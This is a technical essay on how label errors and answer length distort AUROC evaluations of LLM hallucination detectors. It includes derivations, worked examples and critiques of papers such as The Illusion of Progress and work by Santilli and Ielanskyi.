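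Deliberately generated hallucinations can be unusually easy to recognise. In *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection*, Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model to detect them and reached an F1 of 0.996 on the question-answering part of HaluEval. The same method reached only 0.671 and 0.663 on two datasets of naturally occurring errors, so I would give more weight to the Begin results.

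Kulkarni and colleagues also found that a learned metric that works on one task may not work on another. UniEval's consistency score comes from the same suite that follows the judge closely on Llama's few-shot answers, but it averaged 0.50 in area under the precision-recall curve, the level of chance. It reached 0.65 on two Begin datasets, but at its best threshold it labelled every response there a hallucination, which looks accurate when most responses are hallucinations.

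### Where LLM judges go wrong

A judge's labels depend on its prompt. The prompt printed in *The Illusion of Progress* opens with an instruction to answer the question as briefly as possible, and the judge has to infer the grading task from four worked examples. One example accepts a full sentence about Robert Downey Jr. where the reference is only his name, which should make the judge less likely to penalise length. None of the examples shows how to grade a correct answer with a false statement added.

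The prompt that Kulkarni and colleagues used could bring the length problem back. They count two of its five options as hallucinations: a response that conflicts with the source, and one that goes beyond the source while remaining fully consistent with it. Counting both makes sense for a dialogue system that should add nothing to its source. But they apply the same rule to TruthfulQA, a set of factual questions, where an answer can go beyond the reference by adding a true detail. The sentence giving 1813 as the date of *Pride and Prejudice* and naming Jane Austen could fail even if the judge applied the rule correctly.

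Refusals are a separate problem, because "I don't have enough information" makes no false claim. *The Illusion of Progress* nevertheless counts them as hallucinations, and they make up about 27% of the Llama answers labelled that way on both Natural Questions and SQuAD when the prompt includes worked examples. A detector can then score better by recognising stock refusal phrases, or by using the length of refusals if the other answers are only a word or two long. Kulkarni and colleagues used the opposite convention in their tests, where Gemma models often abstained and their scores from the judge improved.

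Mistral refused only 2% to 3% of the Natural Questions items, so the human study of its answers provides little evidence about how to treat refusals. Testers could report refusals separately, which would at least show how much a detector's score depends on them.

Santilli and colleagues suggest that vocabulary or manner of writing might influence both a judge and a detector that asks the model to state its confidence in words. They cite work by Feuer and colleagues on judges that reward style over substance, but did not test this hypothesis. They warn of a more serious problem when the judge and the detector use the same model. The model's mistakes can then appear in both the label and the score, and the detector gets credit for reproducing them.

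Their judge belongs to the same Qwen2.5 family as one of the four models they tested. The human study is somewhat reassuring because it used answers from that model, and a strong bias towards them would have lowered the judge's agreement with the raters. The study doesn't show whether the judge labels answers from Mistral or Falcon, the other families tested, equally well.

### When the judge and the detector share a model

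Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues measured how large this effect can be. Their benchmark, TRIVIA+, contains 3,224 answers to questions that come with source documents. The documents average about 9,300 characters and reach 94,000. Annotators labelled every sentence of each answer, with up to six votes per sentence, and one unfaithful sentence made the whole answer count as a hallucination.

An LLM judge matched these labels only 74.9% of the time. It flagged roughly 47% of the answers, while people flagged about 35%, so it again erred mainly by flagging good answers. The task is hard for people too. After two rounds of training, individual annotators were about 77% accurate, and accuracy rose to 89% when two of them agreed. A judge's accuracy on one-sentence trivia answers is therefore weak evidence of its reliability on long documents.

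The researchers then scored several detectors twice, once against the judge's labels and once against the human ones.

| Detector | F1, judge's labels | F1, human labels | Accuracy, judge's labels | Accuracy, human labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLM judge with three examples added | 0.929 | 0.692 | 0.930 | 0.738 |
| LLM judge with an optimised prompt | 0.912 | 0.670 | 0.913 | 0.718 |
| SelfCheckGPT, using Claude | 0.763 | 0.675 | 0.747 | 0.757 |
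| Fine-tuned Mistral-7B | 0.708 | 0.663 | 0.685 | 0.727 |

The first two detectors appear to be variants of the labelling judge itself, and their accuracy is about 19 points higher against the judge's labels than against human labels. The fine-tuned Mistral's accuracy is four points lower. A tester with only the judge's labels would see a gap of about 24 points between the first and last detectors, instead of one point with human labels.

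None of these detectors reads hidden states. An internal-state detector would face a similar risk if a tester had the answering model judge its own answers, though the risk would probably be smaller for short answers, where judges make fewer mistakes. Using a different model as judge removes the most obvious link, but two models can still share a bias.

Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues also replaced 15% of the human labels with several kinds of error. Flipping labels at random lowered the detectors' F1 by 0.04 to 0.09. Substituting the minority votes of particular annotators changed F1 by at most 0.014, while substituting minority votes drawn from the whole pool lowered it by 0.03 to 0.06. They suggest that people tend to disagree about answers that are also difficult for detectors, so the errors partly offset each other. The same number of wrong labels can therefore affect F1 quite differently,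 depending on which answers are mislabeled.

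## How label errors raise or lower a detector's AUROC

How wrong labels affect a detector's AUROC depends on whether the errors are related to its score. According to Santilli and colleagues, errors unrelated to the score make a detector look closer to chance than it is. When the errors and the score both depend on some property of the answer, such as its length, there is what they call a mutual bias, which can push the measured AUROC up or down.

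### Errors unrelated to the score

AUROC compares an answer labelled correct with an answer labelled incorrect, and either label may be wrong. Let p be the share of "correct" labels that are right, q the share of "incorrect" labels that are right, and A the AUROC that error-free labels would give. There are then four kinds of pair:

| The answer labelled correct is really | The answer labelled incorrect is really | Share of pairs | Chance that the second answer scores higher |
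|---|---|---|---|
| correct | incorrect | pq | A |
| correct | correct | p(1 − q) | 0.5 |
| incorrect | incorrect | (1 − p)q | 0.5 |
| incorrect | correct | (1 − p)(1 − q) | 1 − A |

The last column assumes that label errors are independent of the score given the truth. Among answers that are really correct, the mislabelled ones have the same score distribution as the rest, and the same holds among answers that are really incorrect. Two really correct answers therefore come from the same distribution, and each is equally likely to score higher. If both labels in a pair are wrong, the correct and incorrect answers are swapped, which gives 1 − A.

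The measured AUROC is the sum over the four rows:

measured AUROC = A·pq + 0.5·p(1 − q) + 0.5·(1 − p)q + (1 − A)(1 − p)(1 − q).

Santilli and colleagues leave it in this form, but it simplifies. Write A as 0.5 + (A − 0.5). The 0.5 then multiplies all four shares, which add up to 1. The remainder, A − 0.5, multiplies pq − (1 − p)(1 − q), which equals p + q − 1. So

measured AUROC = 0.5 + (A − 0.5)(p + q − 1).

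With perfect labels the last bracket is 1 and the measured value is A. With p = 0.9 and q = 0.8 the bracket is 0.7, and a detector with a true AUROC of 0.80 measures 0.71. Errors of this kind pull every detector towards 0.5 by the same factor. (Santilli and colleagues call this case "unbiased" in their main text, but their appendix correctly describes the result as biased toward 0.5.)

They call p "TPR" and q "TNR", abbreviations that normally stand for the true positive and true negative rates. The usual true positive rate is the share of correct answers that are labeled "correct", whereas p is the share of "correct" labels that belong to correct answers. Putting the usual rates into the formula therefore gives the wrong number, as the example below shows.

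Label errors don't change the ranking of detectors as long as p + q exceeds 1. Any labelling rule that does better than guessing meets this condition, because p + q − 1 is the share of truly correct answers among those labelled correct, minus their share among those labelled incorrect. ROUGE-L meets it even on the 200 Mistral answers in the human study, a sample that included many of ROUGE-L's errors. On those answers, p is 0.91 and q is 0.40, so the factor p + q − 1 is 0.31. The judge's factor on the same answers is 0.71.

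A small factor still makes detectors hard to tell apart. With a factor of 0.31, two detectors with true AUROCs of 0.80 and 0.76 would measure about 0.59 and 0.58. The better detector would still score higher on average, but a tester would need roughly ten times as many answers to see the difference as clearly as with perfect labels.

### Errors that follow the score

Suppose a model gives 100 answers, of which 40 are correct. Half of the correct answers and half of the incorrect ones are long, so length is unrelated to correctness. The correctness function marks every long correct answer as incorrect and makes no other mistakes.

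| Truth | Label | Short answers | Long answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| correct | correct | 20 | 0 |
| correct | incorrect | 0 | 20 |
| incorrect | incorrect | 30 | 30 |

Consider a detector that gives every long answer a high score and every short answer a low one. Its true AUROC is 0.5. Under the faulty labels, all 20 answers labelled correct are short, while 50 of the 80 labelled incorrect are long. Of the 1,600 pairs of one answer labelled correct and one labelled incorrect, the detector ranks 1,000 in the right order and ties the other 600, which count half. The measured AUROC is 1,300/1,600, or 0.81.

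The independent-error formula would give 0.5 here for any p and q, because A − 0.5 is zero. The errors raise the result in two ways. A quarter of the pairs compare a short correct answer with a mislabelled long one, and the detector ranks all of these in the order the labels imply. The other pairs contain a truly correct and a truly incorrect answer, but the correct one is now always short, so the detector scores 0.75 on them instead of 0.5. The weighted sum is 0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.75 = 0.81.

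A second detector ignores length and has a true AUROC of 0.80. The label errors are independent of its score, so the formula applies. With p = 1 and q = 60/80 = 0.75, it gives a measured AUROC of 0.725. Using the usual rates, 0.5 and 1, would wrongly give 0.65. A tester using these labels would therefore prefer the useless detector to the good one.

The direction of the bias depends on both the detector's score and the correctness function. A detector that gives higher scores to short answers would have an AUROC of 0.19 on the same labels. If the correctness function instead marked every long incorrect answer as correct and made no other errors, the AUROC of the detector that gives higher scores to long answers would fall to 0.14. ROUGE-L recall could produce such errors, since it can mark a long answer that hedges as correct.

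When the answers a detector rates as more reliable are also more likely to be wrongly marked correct, its measured AUROC is higher than independent errors would have made it. Santilli and colleagues conclude that it also exceeds the true AUROC, which goes slightly further than their inequalities show, because independent errors would have pulled a useful detector below its true AUROC. Suppose a perfect detector scores every incorrect answer above every correct one and, among the correct answers, scores a long one above a short one nine times in ten. On the labels above, it measures 0.975, which is more than the 0.875 that independent errors would give but less than its true value of 1. A mutual bias can therefore raise a detector's measured AUROC relative to other detectors' even when that measurement is below its true AUROC.

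Properties other than length could also make label errors depend on the detector's score. The detector normally doesn't use the label, and the correctness function doesn't use the score, so any dependence has to come from something in the question or answer that affects both. Santilli and colleagues suggest rare words as another candidate. If the reference is "rabies" and the model answers "hydrophobia", an old name for the disease, the answer gets a word-overlap score of zero, and a detector based on token probabilities may also flag it because the word is unusual. Flagging this correct answer then counts as a success for the detector. They did not measure this effect, and a confounder like this would be harder to notice than length.

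The published version of Santilli and colleagues' paper reports how each detector score and each correctness label rank-correlates with answer length, and it shows length bias in both scores and labels. Longer answers were less likely to pass ROUGE-L F1 with a threshold of 0.3 (a correlation of −0.6), while the judge's labels had no correlation with length. Among the detector scores, the probability of the whole answer had a correlation with length of 0.9 in magnitude, as expected, since every extra token multiplies the probability by a number below 1.

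The supervised probes are closer to the internal-state detectors, since they read hidden states. A probe trained on ROUGE labels had a correlation with length of 0.7 in magnitude, and a probe trained on the judge's labels had none. Both use the same kind of classifier on the same kind of input, so the labels probably taught the first probe to detect length. If a tester then evaluates it with ROUGE labels as well, the same error enters twice. (The appendix describes the training labels as ROUGE-L recall, but the figures call them F1. F1 fits the result better, because strict recall labels had no correlation with length in the same data.)

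If label errors were independent of all the detectors' scores, changing the correctness function would change the AUROCs but leave the detectors in the same order, apart from sampling noise. But Santilli and colleagues found that the relative standing of sequence probability, perplexity and the probes changed considerably when the correctness function changed. They suggest that a dependence between label errors and scores may also explain why sequence probability ranked so high in the original LM-Polygraph benchmark.

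### EigenScore on Natural Questions

The formula also lets us check published results for dependent errors, by testing whether random labelling mistakes could produce the reported difference in AUROC. For Mistral's zero-shot answers to Natural Questions, *The Illusion of Progress* reports an AUROC of 0.873 for EigenScore under ROUGE-L labels and 0.669 under the judge's labels.

Take the judge's labels as the truth, so that A = 0.669. By the earlier calculation, at least 34% of ROUGE-L's "incorrect" labels are then wrong, so q is at most 0.66. The most favourable case has p = 1. Independent errors would then give

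0.5 + (0.669 − 0.5) × 0.66 ≈ 0.61.

The judge accepts a fixed number of answers overall, so any lower value of p would also lower q, which makes 0.61 an upper limit. EigenScore looked much better under ROUGE-L than under the judge, whereas independent errors should have made it look worse. Only errors that depend on the score can explain the excess of about 0.26.

Independent label errors are unlikely to explain the reported AUROC of 0.873, even if the judge also makes mistakes and EigenScore's true AUROC is higher than 0.669. With such errors, even a perfect detector (A = 1) could reach only 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.66 = 0.83. Sampling error is unlikely to explain the gap between 0.83 and 0.873, since it should be around 0.01 with about 280 answers labelled correct and 3,300 labelled incorrect.

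A perfect detector could reach an AUROC of 0.873 with independent label errors only if no more than about 31% of Mistral's answers were really correct, rather than the 39% the judge estimated. The human study makes this implausible. The judge's errors in that study were mostly correct answers marked wrong, so 39% is more likely to be too low than too high.

This argument shows that the errors depend on EigenScore's value, but not why. Length is the likely reason, since ROUGE-L penalises it directly and *The Illusion of Progress* reports a correlation of 0.894 between EigenScore and length for Mistral. Another property correlated with length could also contribute.

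### Repeating the same answer

*The Illusion of Progress* also tried to isolate length by experiment. It took Mistral's answers and duplicated their sentences, which makes an answer longer without adding or removing any facts. The AUROC rose on all three datasets:

| Dataset | Original | 1 repetition | 2 repetitions | 4 repetitions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 0.852 | 0.935 | 0.955 | 0.964 |
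| SQuAD | 0.842 | 0.894 | 0.909 | 0.948 |
| TriviaQA | 0.843 | 0.901 | 0.907 | 0.919 |

Part of the mechanism follows from the limit on length under ROUGE-L F1, which is 5.7 times the reference at a threshold of 0.3. With r repetitions the answer is r + 1 times as long, but it still can't share more words than the reference has. The original answer must therefore be r + 1 times shorter to pass:

| Words in the reference | Longest original answer that passes | After 1 repetition | After 2 | After 4 |
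|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 11 | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| 3 | 17 | 8 | 5 | 3 |
| 5 | 28 | 14 | 9 | 5 |

After four repetitions, an answer passes only if the original was about as short as the reference. The shortest answers are labelled correct and nearly all the others are labelled hallucinations, so a score that tends to rise with length will separate the two groups more easily than before. A human rater would presumably give a repeated answer the same label as the original, so repetition would not create this advantage with human labels.

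The table omits the detector's name. Its starting values match those of perplexity under ROUGE labels for Mistral's zero-shot answers on Natural Questions and TriviaQA, but not on SQuAD, where perplexity has an AUROC of 0.516 and the table starts at 0.842. The choice of detector matters because repeating an answer can change the detector's score as well as the label. A model can easily predict the second copy of a sentence, so repetition would normally lower perplexity, while it would raise a plain word count. Some of the rise in AUROC might therefore come from changes in the score. The experiment would isolate the effect of the labels better if it kept each detector's original scores and recalculated only the labels, or if it also reported AUROC for the same repeated answers under the judge's labels.

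### A second analysis of label errors

Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods*, made a similar analysis at about the same time. Their first case is random noise that flips each label with probability e, which gives

measured AUROC = A(1 − 2e) + e.

This is the formula above with p = q = 1 − e. The two formulas agree when half of the answers are correct, which Ielanskyi and colleagues assume in their derivation. When the classes are unequal, the same noise can lower the measured AUROC more. If only 10% of answers are correct and 10% of labels flip at random, half of the answers labeled correct are actually wrong. A detector with a true AUROC of 0.80 then has a measured AUROC of 0.65, while the balanced formula gives 0.74. The version with p and q is safer because low accuracies are common in these tests.

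Their second case covers errors that fall on particular answers. They split the AUROC into contributions from pairs with two right labels, pairs with two wrong labels, and mixed pairs with one of each. They set the chance of a correct order in a mixed pair to 0.5 "by symmetry". This holds if the mislabelled answers of a class score like the rest of that class, but it fails for the errors that length produces. In the 100-answer example, each mixed pair compares a short correct answer with a long correct one, and the detector that follows length always gives the long one a higher score. Their formula yields 0.69 there, while the actual value is 0.81, so the formula accounts for only part of the inflation. They found practically no bias when they checked the formula on synthetic data, but such a check can reveal the problem only if the synthetic errors depend on the score.

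Their experiments show how much a researcher can change a method's ranking by choosing the correctness function. For each detection method, they picked the function and settings that favoured it most, then counted how often it came in the top three on question-answering tests. EigenScore did so in 12.5% of cases under an average of several judges, and in 25% under the most favourable function. Perplexity went from 12.5% to 44%, and answer length alone from 31% to 56%. Picking the best of many outcomes would raise these rates somewhat even if the functions differed only by chance, so we can't tell from these figures which way any one function is biased.

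They also traced one source of disagreement to the software. Widely used implementations of BLEU and ROUGE-2 return zero when either text is shorter than the word sequences they count (four words for BLEU, two for ROUGE-2), so a correct one-word answer is automatically marked wrong. Because this error affects short answers, it could lower the AUROC of a detector that tracks answer length, which is the opposite of ROUGE-L F1's effect.

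Ielanskyi and colleagues propose four remedies. The first is to use several judges with different models and prompts, calculate a detector's AUROC from each judge's labels, and average the results. With one judge, the standard deviation of the AUROC could reach 0.04, enough to hide many differences between detectors. Using four judges halved it, and using more than about ten reduced it little further. The judge calls cost them about 40 dollars in total.

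Averaging reduces the variation that comes from which judges are drawn, but it can't remove a bias that all the judges share. The halved standard deviation isn't evidence of better labels. The judges were drawn at random with replacement from a fixed pool, and the mean of four such draws always has half the standard deviation of one. If label errors pull each judge's AUROC towards 0.5, they pull the average towards 0.5 too. Combining the judges' labels before computing the AUROC can reduce this pull. Suppose that three judges are each right 90% of the time, make independent errors, and label equal numbers of correct and incorrect answers. A detector with a true AUROC of 0.80 gets 0.74 under each judge, so its average is also 0.74. Under their majority vote it gets 0.78. Real judges tend to make some of the same mistakes, so the gain would be smaller in practice.

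Disagreement among judges did help to find bad questions. Ielanskyi and colleagues inspected the 15 TriviaQA items on which their judges disagreed most, and most had obvious labelling problems. One question asks what kodkod, margay, oncilla and caracal are types of, and the reference answer is "(Wild) at", presumably a damaged "wild cat". Another asks who became prime minister of Canada "last year". Vague questions like the second might also be a confounder, because they could make a model's sampled answers vary, which raises EigenScore, and also cause a reasonable answer to be marked wrong for not matching the reference.

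Their second remedy is to use tasks that a program can check exactly. They chose BigCodeBench, where unit tests check whether generated code works, and COLLIE, where a text must satisfy stated constraints. This removes nearly all label errors, but these tasks don't test factual answers. EigenScore did well on the longer outputs of the coding task, but it might rank differently on trivia questions with perfect labels.

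The third remedy is to test detectors without judging answers. A tester can check whether a detector's scores are higher for unanswerable questions, or whether they rise as the tester shuffles more of the words in the passage a question refers to. The tester already knows which questions are unanswerable and how many words were shuffled, so neither test needs a correctness function. But a detector could pass both tests and still miss a confident false answer to an ordinary question. Exact labels also don't rule out length as an explanation for a detector's scores, since the length of the generated answer was itself a very strong detector in the shuffling test.

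Finally, they combine the results with Elo ratings, the system used to rank chess players. Each pairing of a dataset and a model counts as a game between two detectors, and the detector with the higher AUROC wins. A lead of 400 points corresponds to odds of about ten to one that the higher-rated detector wins a game. The ratings make a large set of results easier to read and allow comparisons between detectors tested on only partly overlapping tasks. They don't correct for label errors, so if a mutual bias gives the wrong detector the higher AUROC, that still counts as a win.

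## Why hidden-state scores follow answer length

Faulty labels can inflate a detector's measured performance through answer length only if its score varies with length. Several hidden-state scores divide by the number of tokens, but this does not necessarily remove the effect of length.

It doesn't, for reasons that differ from score to score. Part of the dependence on length follows from the formulas alone, and part follows only if language models behave in a certain way. The rest is correlation that researchers have measured without establishing its cause. (Logarithms below are natural unless stated otherwise.)

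### LogDet

The determinant of a Gram matrix has a geometric meaning that shows what each added token does. Take the token vectors in order. The first contributes its squared length, and each later one contributes its squared distance from the span of the earlier vectors, which is everything that weighted sums of them can reach. The determinant is the product of these contributions, so

log det G = log d₁² + log d₂² + … + log d_m²,

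where d₁ is the first vector's length and each later d is a distance from the span. For two vectors of length 1 with a cosine similarity of 0.9, the contributions are 1 and 1 − 0.81 = 0.19, and LogDet is log(0.19)/2, or −0.83.

This identity is exact, so LogDet is the average of how much each token adds to the ones before it. Dividing by m turns the sum into an average, but that average stays constant as an answer grows only if the new tokens add as much as the old ones did. Suppose the first four tokens each have a squared distance of 1, and every later token has a squared distance of 0.01 because the earlier tokens nearly determine it.

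| Tokens in the answer | Sum of log squared distances | LogDet |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 0 |
| 8 | −18.4 | −2.3 |
| 20 | −73.7 | −3.7 |

A higher LogDet counts as stronger evidence of hallucination, so the longer answer looks more reliable here. The arithmetic is certain, but it assumes that later tokens add little, which is a guess about language models. That guess is plausible for an answer that repeats itself or restates the question, but less plausible for one that keeps adding facts.

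The prompt complicates this further, since Sriramanan and colleagues include its tokens in m. Let the n prompt tokens have an average log squared distance of a, and the L answer tokens an average of b. Then

LogDet = (n·a + L·b) / (n + L).

As the answer grows, LogDet moves from a towards b, so it rises if b is greater than a and falls if b is less than a. For a 20-token prompt with a = −3, lengthening the answer from 5 to 20 tokens raises LogDet from −2.8 to −2.5 if b is −2, but lowers it from −3.2 to −3.5 if b is −4.

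Implementations may also make scores depend on length. *Self-Attention as Transport* (2026), a paper on the limits of spectral detectors, attributes a term that scales as log(n − 1), where n is the number of tokens, to LLM-Check's centring matrix, which subtracts a mean from the vectors. But the formula that Sriramanan and colleagues printed for LLM-Check has no centring, and they mention a centred covariance matrix only when they describe *INSIDE*. The extra term presumably comes from their code. If so, two testers who both report "LogDet" may have computed different quantities.

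The same paper finds a related problem in EigenTrack, a detector that compares the eigenvalues of hidden states with the Marchenko–Pastur law. That law gives the range expected for the eigenvalues of pure noise, which depends on the ratio of hidden dimensions to tokens. With 4,096 dimensions and noise of variance 1, the upper end of the range is 81 for 64 tokens and 25 for 256. EigenTrack's reference range therefore changes with answer length even if the hidden states have the same structure.

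### The attention score

The attention score averages the log of each token's attention to itself. Attention weights must add up to 1, so a token late in the text has more competitors for the same total. If attention were uniform, the token at position j would give itself 1/j, and the average over m tokens would be

−(log 1 + log 2 + … + log m)/m ≈ 1 − log m.

Doubling the length then lowers the score by about log 2, or 0.69. The approximation is slightly too high for short answers, so the table below uses the exact sum. It also includes the case where a prompt comes before the answer and the average covers both, as in the original definition.

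| Tokens in the answer | No prompt | 50-token prompt | 1,000-token prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | −0.96 | −3.06 | −5.92 |
| 20 | −2.12 | −3.29 | −5.93 |
| 100 | −3.64 | −4.03 | −6.01 |

Without a prompt, the 100-token answer scores 2.68 lower than the 5-token answer. A 50-token prompt reduces the gap to 0.97, and a 1,000-token prompt reduces it to 0.09. Answer length therefore has little effect on the score when the answer follows a long source document, provided the prompts are about equally long. If they aren't, the score will follow prompt length instead.

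Real attention is very uneven. In a worked example by Sriramanan and colleagues, a passage about a dinosaur documentary follows a prompt with five reference texts. Within a few phrases, the log-attention of individual tokens, averaged over heads, ranges from about −4.5 to −7.5. In three phrases that contain an error, the average is higher than in the true versions by 0.43, 0.77 and 0.29. These differences are much larger than the 0.09 that length produces after a long prompt, though they would shrink when averaged over the whole passage. Doubling the length of an answer that has no prompt has an effect of the same order as these differences, so length distorts the score more for a short trivia question.

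The uniform model also predicts that ROUGE-L F1 labels will make the attention score look worse than it is, because higher scores count as more suspect and length lowers them. I know of no measured correlation between this score and the length of ordinary answers. Sriramanan and colleagues mention that hallucinated passages still tend to score higher when the two versions differ in length, but they give no figures for such pairs.

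### Effective rank and the D-Score

Effective rank depends on length more directly. The entropy in its formula is over m proportions and has a maximum of log m, reached when the proportions are equal, so effective rank cannot exceed m. A one-token answer always scores 1, and a three-token answer scores at most 3, whether it is true or false.

A simple case shows why the score should often rise with length, which an upper limit alone doesn't prove. Suppose all m token vectors have norm 1 and every pair has a cosine similarity of 0.5. The Gram matrix then has one eigenvalue of 1 + (m − 1)/2, and all its other eigenvalues are 0.5.

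| Tokens | LogDet | Effective rank |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | −0.14 | 1.8 |
| 5 | −0.33 | 3.4 |
| 20 | −0.54 | 8.1 |
| 100 | −0.65 | 19.4 |

Only the number of tokens changes from row to row, but effective rank grows more than tenfold while LogDet falls slightly. Both scores use the same eigenvalues, and people often describe both as measures of how spread out the hidden states are. They move in opposite directions because a new token that largely overlaps with the others still adds a small direction of its own, which raises the count of directions in effective rank and lowers the average log-eigenvalue in LogDet.

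According to the appendix of *The Illusion of Progress*, a low effective rank may indicate that the model is ignoring context and hallucinating, while a high one suggests a richer and better-grounded answer. But in the paper's own data, effective rank rises with answer length, and it performs very well under labels that mark long answers as wrong. These results make sense only if a high effective rank counts as a sign of hallucination, which contradicts the paper's rationale but is what we would expect if the score followed length.

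The D-Score starts from the opposite intuition, that a false claim makes the model represent both the claim and some counter-evidence, which adds directions. It counts the singular values of the hidden-state matrix that are at least 1/τ times the largest, where τ is a chosen tolerance. A theorem in *D-Score* states that if a "conflict" component is orthogonal to the rest of the representation and has q strong enough directions, the score increases by at least q. The proof is sound, but it doesn't depend on the added component representing a conflict. A second true sentence about an unrelated subject would raise the score in the same way if its hidden states met the same conditions.

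Raimondi and colleagues, who devised the score, acknowledge much of this. They note that the score cannot exceed the number of tokens, and that long, diverse or complex texts could also produce a high value. They leave a breakdown of results by length to future work, which they say would clarify whether the score partly reflects differences in text length between datasets.

We can't infer the strength of the effect from the limit alone. In the example with equal similarities, the largest singular value grows with the length of the text while the others stay the same size. With τ = 10, the D-Score equals the number of tokens for texts of up to 99 tokens, then drops to 1 for longer texts. In real data, the smaller singular values are not all equal, so the change would be more gradual, but the example shows that a count relative to the largest value can fall as well as rise as the text gets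 longer.

In the same paper, the D-Score's AUROC on FAVA-Annotation with Llama-3-8B is 67.0 and LogDet's is 57.1. Longer passages tend to contain more errors, so if the D-Score rises with passage length and LogDet falls, length would raise the D-Score's AUROC and lower LogDet's. That could account for some of the ten-point gap. The paper compares the D-Score with LogDet, perplexity and two entropies, but these comparisons would not settle the question. A comparison with a plain token count could.

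### EigenScore and semantic entropy

To compute EigenScore, Chen and colleagues represent each sampled answer by one vector, so ten samples give a 10 × 10 matrix whether the answers are single words or paragraphs. Answer length can therefore affect the score only through the contents of the vectors, mainly through how much they differ from one another.

The EigenScore values printed by Chen and colleagues fit base-10 logarithms of the eigenvalues, so an eigenvalue at the minimum of 0.001 counts as −3. If one different answer among ten otherwise identical samples raises such an eigenvalue to 1, the score rises from −2.63 to −2.33. EigenScore therefore roughly counts the distinct answers, giving more weight to answers whose vectors lie further apart.

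Sampled answers are more likely to differ when they are longer. If two samples that have matched so far choose the same next token 95% of the time, two three-token answers will match completely 86% of the time, but two twenty-token answers will do so only 36% of the time. The differences may be trivial, such as one answer opening with "The answer is" and another with "It was". Chen and colleagues hoped that hidden states would capture meaning without being affected by such variation. Hidden states probably do this in part, but Chen and colleagues used the hidden state of the last token, which also reflects what that token is and how the sentence ends.

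The strength of this effect should depend on the sampling settings. Chen and colleagues used a temperature of 0.5 and sampled from the model's five most likely tokens. *The Illusion of Progress* used a temperature of 1.0, which makes unlikely tokens more frequent. Its samples should diverge sooner, so EigenScore may follow length more closely there than in the original tests.

The effect of length also depends on how the code builds the vectors. *OpenHalDet* (2026), a benchmark for comparing detectors, computes EigenScore from the average of the hidden states over all generated tokens, by default from the last layer, whereas Chen and colleagues used the last token at the middle layer. If token vectors varied independently around a common centre, the variance of their average would shrink in proportion to 1/L for an answer of L tokens. The averaged vectors of long answers would then lie closer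 together, which would lower the score. Real token vectors are not independent, so the net effect has to be measured, and a correlation between length and score found with one version of EigenScore may not hold for the other.

Semantic entropy depends on answer length through both the grouping of answers and their probabilities. Two long answers can agree on the main fact and still fail to entail each other, because each adds a detail that the other lacks. They then form separate groups, which raises the entropy. Santilli and colleagues point out that the method may also depend on length because it uses the probabilities of whole answers, which fall with every extra token. A group of short answers can therefore outweigh an equally reasonable group of long ones and lower the entropy. A length-normalised version reduces this second effect but does not change the grouping.

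### Measured correlations

*The Illusion of Progress* reports how strongly each score correlates with answer length for its two models.

| Score | Llama | Mistral |
|---|---|---|
| EigenScore | 0.826 | 0.894 |
| Effective rank | 0.763 | 0.803 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.436 | 0.631 |
| Length-normalised entropy | 0.305 | −0.753 |
| LogDet | −0.185 | 0.311 |
| Perplexity | 0.841 | −0.423 |

These are Pearson coefficients, so the square of each is the share of the variation in the score that a straight-line relation with length accounts for. For EigenScore, that share is 68% with Llama and 80% with Mistral. The paper doesn't state which dataset or prompt the table uses, or whether length refers to the labelled answer or an average over the samples, so small differences between the rows deserve little weight.

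Effective rank behaves as its formula suggests. On Mistral, EigenScore has the highest correlation with length, but its formula doesn't include length, so the cause is harder to identify. Longer answers could produce more varied samples, as in the calculation above. Alternatively, a question that the model can't answer might lead it to write longer answers and to give different answers from one sample to the next. EigenScore would then be measuring real uncertainty that also lengthens answers. Either explanation would produce the same correlation, so the correlation doesn't establish the table caption's claim that sophisticated methods "primarily capture length effects".

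LogDet is the clearest exception. Length accounts for about 3% of its variation with Llama and 10% with Mistral, and the correlation changes sign between the two models. This is possible under the formula with prompt tokens, where the effect of length depends on whether the answer's tokens add more or less than the prompt's. Length explains LogDet less well than it explains EigenScore or effective rank.

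Perplexity's correlation with length also changes sign, but both correlations are larger. As with LogDet, dividing by the number of tokens fails because later tokens differ from earlier ones. Suppose a model gives one uncertain word, such as a date, a probability of 0.2 and every other word 0.95. Perplexity is 1.77 for a three-word answer and 1.20 for a twelve-word answer, although the model is equally unsure of the date. A model that adds predictable phrases around its answer would produce the negative correlation seen for Mistral. The strong positive correlation for Llama needs another explanation, perhaps long answers that drift into unlikely text. Because perplexity is an exponential, a few extreme answers can also strongly affect the Pearson coefficient.

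Sriramanan and colleagues recognised this dilution and proposed a windowed entropy, which averages uncertainty over short overlapping stretches of the answer and keeps the highest average, so that one doubtful phrase still affects the score of a long answer. This avoids the dilution but introduces the opposite dependence on length. Adding text leaves the earlier windows unchanged and adds new ones, so the maximum can rise but never fall.

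Following length helps a detector only on datasets where longer answers are more often hallucinated. *Self-Attention as Transport* reports a correlation between hallucination and response length of 0.70 on HaluEval, −0.21 on MedHallu (a medical dataset) and −0.13 on TruthfulQA, though the last could be due to chance. A score that rises with length would look excellent on HaluEval and slightly worse than chance on MedHallu, even though it measures the same thing on both.

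### Repeated and truncated responses

Correlations from ordinary answers can't separate length from everything that goes with it. An experiment that edits the answers comes closer, and Yeats and colleagues ran one, though for a different purpose. They wanted to know which kinds of hallucination LogDet, the attention score and matrix entropy detect. (Matrix entropy is the logarithm of effective rank, so it ranks answers identically.)

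The experiment used generated questions with numerical answers in three domains: multiplication, the years of historical events, and counting how often a word appears in a sequence. Every response followed a template that restates the question, such as "The answer to 'What is 46 × 53?' is 2438." The responses were then altered and fed to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and its internal states were recorded as if it had written the text.

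The "incoherence" versions repeat the whole response several times with a different number each time. The "incompleteness" versions cut the response off early with an end-of-text token. The table gives the AUROCs for the most severe versions.

| Score | Repeated, math | Repeated, history | Repeated, counting | Cut short, math | Cut short, history | Cut short, counting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
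| LogDet | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.86 |
| Attention score | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.13 | 0.99 | 0.92 | 0.93 |
| Matrix entropy | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.00 | 0.33 | 0.50 |

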